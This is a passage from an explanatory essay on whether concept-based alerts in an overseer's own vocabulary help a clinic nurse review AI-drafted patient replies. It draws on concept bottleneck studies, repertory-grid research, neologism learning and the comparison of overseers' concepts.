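The detector fails on near misses. Ten of the 12 it wrongly flagged went to patients whom the clinic had asked to write. The specification and the judge's instructions both exclude these cases, but the clinic made the requests by phone and recorded them in a call log that the judge never receives, so a better-worded definition wouldn't help. The clinic adds the call log to the judge's input, and the investigator repeats the test with 30 new near misses. The detector flags 4 of them and still passes the other checks.

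A detector that passes its tests once may fail later, so the clinic should keep the test cases and rerun them whenever it changes the language model, the instructions or the records that the judge receives. If a detector keeps failing, having no alert is better for the nurse than having one with a misleading name.

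## Whether an overseer's own vocabulary improves oversight

The nurse could have a full set of detectors that pass their tests and still review drafts no better than before. She might ignore the alerts or believe false ones. Researchers have measured how much concept explanations help people make decisions, but have done much less to test whether it matters whose concepts the explanations use.

### What concept explanations do for people

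Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told apart two species of sparrow. Each person saw ten items, eight of which a concept bottleneck model with six concepts had classified correctly. One group worked unaided, and a second saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on and off to see whether the answer changed.

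| Share of correct answers | Unaided | Answer only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, when the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

In the email study, people did better with every kind of help than with none, but in the bird study only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people. Concepts did not significantly raise overall accuracy in either study compared with showing people only the answer.

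An overseer's main job is to catch the model's mistakes, so the cases the model got wrong matter most. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This is the most encouraging result for concept-based oversight, but each person saw only two such emails, from a pool of six, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The bird study did not replicate it. Its averages imply that, on birds the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right only about half the time and unaided people about 70% of the time, although the difference was not significant. Concepts may have made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

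People who could edit the concepts mostly did so sensibly. In the bird study, they changed 33% of wrongly detected concepts and 5% of correct ones. They were right more often on birds where they had changed a concept (88%, compared with 79%). But about a third of the people in each study never changed one. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than for people who saw only the answer. This gain may arise because people who edit concepts try harder. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because they saw no comparable improvement with emails. However, the same exclusion raised the email group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people, which looks like a similar gain.

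They conclude that concepts help most when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to recognize, and people interact with the model. This is sensible advice, but the two tasks differed in too many ways to test each condition separately. The email concepts were more subjective, yet concepts significantly helped people resist the model's mistakes only in the email task.

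Wrong detections may also reduce trust. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model had classified correctly, each wrongly detected concept lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 28% for people who could not edit the concepts, though that drop could easily be chance (p = 0.415). Accuracy did not fall for people who could edit them, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence for giving the nurse a way to mark an alert as wrong.

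Other studies also had mixed results. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found concepts helpful, but letting people correct them did not significantly improve accuracy and could lead to over-trust. In *XSearch* (2026), developers chose between plausible pieces of code. When the tool highlighted the concepts in a search query and the code that matched them, developers were right 80% of the time, compared with 69.5% without highlighting, and finished 38% sooner.

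Asking people whether an explanation is good is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) looked at cases in which people thought a situation was dangerous and the AI did not, which is when an overseer most needs to notice a wrong concept. Participants rated the AI similarly whether its concepts were precise or wrong, and only irrelevant concepts lowered the ratings further.

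### Whose concepts they were

Bogani and colleagues took the concepts in the email and bird studies from existing datasets instead of having participants choose them, and renamed several to make them clearer. For example, participants saw "update notification" when a detector trained on the feature "curiosity" fired. When two of the researchers labeled the emails by hand, they agreed on only 74% of the labels, compared with 90% for the birds. The detector for requests to open an attachment found just 7% of the test emails with that feature, although the model's final answers were 92% accurate.

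These experiments therefore show how people perform with other people's concepts, some of which were badly detected. An overseer might do better with her own. A concept such as "I'd want to ring this one" is vague to a stranger, but the nurse may recognize it easily if she applied it consistently in her retests. The closest evidence for this prediction comes from repertory grids.

### Elicited and supplied constructs

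Grid users have long argued over whether to elicit constructs or supply them. Much of the evidence concerns how extremely people rate things. In 1962, Cromwell and Caldwell had 44 students rate acquaintances on six constructs of their own and six from other students. The students gave more extreme ratings on their own constructs. Landfield found the same when clients rated themselves on their own constructs and on their therapists'. Researchers took such results as a sign that people find their own constructs more meaningful.

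Yorke doubts that extreme ratings show this, because the best value on an important construct may be in the middle, as between "bold" and "shy". In 1970, Warr and Coffman had 31 students rate twelve people on twelve of their own constructs and twelve that the researchers had chosen carefully. Ratings on the two sets were about equally extreme. A well-chosen generic vocabulary might therefore be as easy for the nurse to apply as her own. Even if she applied her own concepts more decisively, her judgments could still be wrong.

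Yorke still answers "a qualified 'yes'" when he asks whether elicited constructs are superior, but his reason is communication. If a researcher supplies a word, the person has to interpret it, and the researcher then has to interpret how the person used it. Elicitation removes the first step, and the conversation helps with the second. Yorke once asked 29 college lecturers which qualities tend to go together in a person. For five of them, "conscientious" seemed to imply dull and unimaginative, which he would have missed by looking only at the group's average. Similarly, if the nurse takes "thorough" to mean long-winded, a clinic's alert that a draft is "not thorough" will reassure her.

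He also accepts supplied constructs when a researcher needs to ask about something specific. Olson, who interviewed science teachers, used five of their constructs and five of his own, which he kept hidden until they had given theirs. The clinic could likewise elicit the nurse's concepts and then add a few for dangers she didn't mention.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare a personal vocabulary with a generic one in AI oversight. The closest is *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), which adapts explanations to listeners' preferences and tested explanations with 40 people and five bird species. The results varied by species. People identified a Wilson's warbler 60% of the time from one kind of explanation and 36% from another. However, the method chooses facts to suit the listener rather than using the listener's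 own concepts.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Each nurse would review drafts with three sets of alerts, one in the nurse's own elicited vocabulary, one in a colleague's and one in the clinic's standard vocabulary. The colleague's set controls for the possibility that elicited concepts may be better simply because an investigator spent hours on them. The detectors would have to be equally good in all three sets, and the researchers would need to know which drafts were faulty. The researchers would then compare how many faulty drafts the nurses held and how many good ones they sent with each set.

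If the true difference between two sets is as large as the one for the misclassified emails, 55% against 68%, the researchers would need about 216 faulty drafts per set to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 20 nurses, that is 11 faulty drafts per nurse for each set. If one draft in eight is faulty, each nurse would review about 260 drafts, which would take seven shifts at forty drafts a shift. The experiment would have to be larger if the benefit varied a lot between nurses, but a hospital or an AI company could easily run it.

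### When the overseer's concepts are mistaken or biased

A detector that reproduces the nurse's concept will also reproduce any prejudice in it. Gaines and Shaw recall that Kelly thought some constructs are "definitely poor implements". Yorke gives the example of stereotypes, in which anyone classified as female is automatically classified as emotional and timid too. Suppose the nurse is more willing to send a reassuring draft when she thinks someone "makes a fuss", and she applies this concept more often to women than to men who write the same things. A detector trained on her labels would learn the same bias, and its alerts would make the prejudice look objective.

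But elicitation doesn't create the prejudice, and writing the concept down lets the investigator test it. As with the unstated reason for a medicine, she could use paired messages, in this case 40 messages each written in one version from a man and one from a woman. Suppose the overseer's answer on "makes a fuss" differs between versions for 12 messages, and in 10 of these the overseer applies it only to the woman. If the patient's sex made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 26 tries. The investigator should then keep the concept in the record of how the overseer decides, but leave it out of the alerts.

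Ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with, because alerts that match the overseer's judgment can't add much to it. Suppose 25 of 200 drafts are faulty and the nurse would catch 20 of them unaided. Detectors in her own vocabulary flag 18 of those 20 and one of the five she would miss. A generic set flags 14 of the 20 and three of the five. Her own set matches her judgment much more closely, but if she acts on every correct alert, she will catch 21 faulty drafts with it and 23 with the generic set.

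A detector that closely agrees with the overseer has therefore captured her concept, but it may not improve her decisions. Alerts in her own vocabulary could still help on a busy shift, when she misses things she would normally catch. She may also be more likely to notice when one of these alerts is wrong. But the clinic should add supplied concepts for faults she is known to overlook, such as the missing advice in R9. It should also teach her those concepts with examples, since she may not understand them as readily as her own.

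### When she has no word for it

An overseer's vocabulary may also lack words for what a model is doing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that even the concepts they seem to share differ on close inspection. The Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, and it may have recognized a pattern that people had no concept for. Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing new words, both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. New words also help researchers avoid assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one, as they might if they called a feature inside a network "sentiment".

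Hewitt and colleagues think the gap will probably widen as machines surpass people, although some people expect it to close as models improve. Others think existing language can already describe any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description might always be possible, but object that conversation would be clumsy if people had to describe a house each time they mentioned one. That objection doesn't apply to a concept specification, because the nurse can read the long description once and then refer to the concept by a short name.

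The objection is more serious for some kinds of judgment than for others. The nurse decides whether a reply is good for a patient, and her training covers most of what matters. Someone who reviews a model's mathematical proofs, or wants to know why it wrote a particular sentence, is more likely to need concepts that nobody has named. Concept frustration and similar methods can suggest candidates, and grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. Hewitt and colleagues stress that a new concept has to be close enough to what the learner already understands. That is a reason to find out which concepts the overseer has before teaching new ones.

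Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea by adding made-up words to a small open model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model represents each word or word fragment by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers left the rest of the model unchanged and adjusted only the new word's embedding, E, to minimize

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) over the training examples.

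Here x is a question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, y⁺ is an answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the model's usual answer. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻. The researchers used 2,100 examples for each of seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On new questions, the words moved the model's behavior an average of 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

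The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested each description by using it in place of the word. Long descriptions, which a second model had summarized from Gemma's replies, had 83% of the intended effect on average. But a description can have the intended effect on a model and still mislead a person. For a word that meant "one sentence long", Gemma gave the synonym "lack". Asking for a "lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened another model's answers. The description of the word for wrong answers worked better than the word itself, although it called for truncated sentences and random characters.

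Most of these concepts came from the researchers, so the experiments mainly show that people can teach a model a word. They provide much less evidence about whether people can learn a model's concepts. In one exception, the new word meant an answer to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The small model gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead.

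The method might suit a concept that the nurse can recognize but not explain, because it learns from examples instead of a definition. But the researchers trained words that change what a model writes, and did not test them for judging drafts. The clinic would also need access to the model's embeddings and probably more examples than the nurse has time to label.

### When a second overseer takes over

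The nurse will eventually go on leave or change jobs, and research cited in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) suggests that her replacement may attach different meanings to the same words. In *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, Shaw and Gaines describe four possible outcomes when two people compare their terms and the distinctions behind them. Most of their examples come from geographers who rated mapmaking techniques.

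| Outcome | Term | Distinction | Shaw and Gaines's example | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Same | Same | Two geographers use "interval data" and "nominal data" alike | Both nurses apply "contradicts the chart" to R4 |
| Conflict | Same | Different | They disagree on whether one technique "requires a model", because they mean different things by "model" | Only the second nurse applies "reassures beyond the facts" to R8, because one normal blood test doesn't explain the tiredness |
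| Correspondence | Different | Same | One says "low-level data" where the other says "nominal data" | "Keeps coming back with a new question" and "something else going on" both pick out R5 and R6 |
| Contrast | Different | Different | One person proves a theorem by algebra and another by geometry; the geographers' data had no clear case | The second nurse has nothing like "she can't do that" |

To find out which outcome applies, the two nurses would first compare their grids for the same drafts. A construct that closely matches one of the other nurse's is a correspondence, and one with no match is a contrast. Each nurse would then rate the drafts on the other's constructs without seeing the original ratings. If the two nurses' ratings on a construct agree closely, there is consensus, and if they agree poorly, there is conflict.

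Shaw and Gaines score each match from 0 to 100, and count scores above 80 as agreement and below 70 as disagreement. If the nurses' ratings of ten replies on "reassures beyond the facts" differ by a total of 14 points out of a possible 40, the score is 65, which counts as a conflict. Random ratings would average about 60 and reach 80 about 2% of the time. But if a program compares one construct with ten others, reversing scales where that raises the score, at least one random match will reach 80 about a third of the time. An apparent correspondence therefore needs checking on more drafts.

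The classification can also change. The geographers' construct about whether a technique "honours data points" scored 50 in one comparison and 86.5 in another, which used ratings from a different stage of the study. The nurses should discuss the results before the clinic changes any alerts.

A conflict is the most dangerous outcome because the new nurse recognizes the alert's name but uses it for a different concept. The clinic should rename the alert or build a new detector from her labels. For a correspondence, it can keep the detector and change only the name. For a contrast, the new nurse can learn the concept from its specification and examples, or switch the alert off. All this may be easier between two nurses at one clinic than between a clinic and a software company. *Alignment Games* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that shared language and norms make concepts more alike within a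 community but not across communities.

Yorke warns that merging everyone's concepts into one list produces average constructs that nobody holds. The clinic might do better to start from one person whose concepts cover most of the others'. One of the geographers had close matches for 71% of one colleague's constructs and 63% of another's, though that geographer had also supplied the most constructs, which made chance matches more likely. Whichever list the clinic uses, the new nurse should complete a short elicitation before the old alerts can influence her answers.
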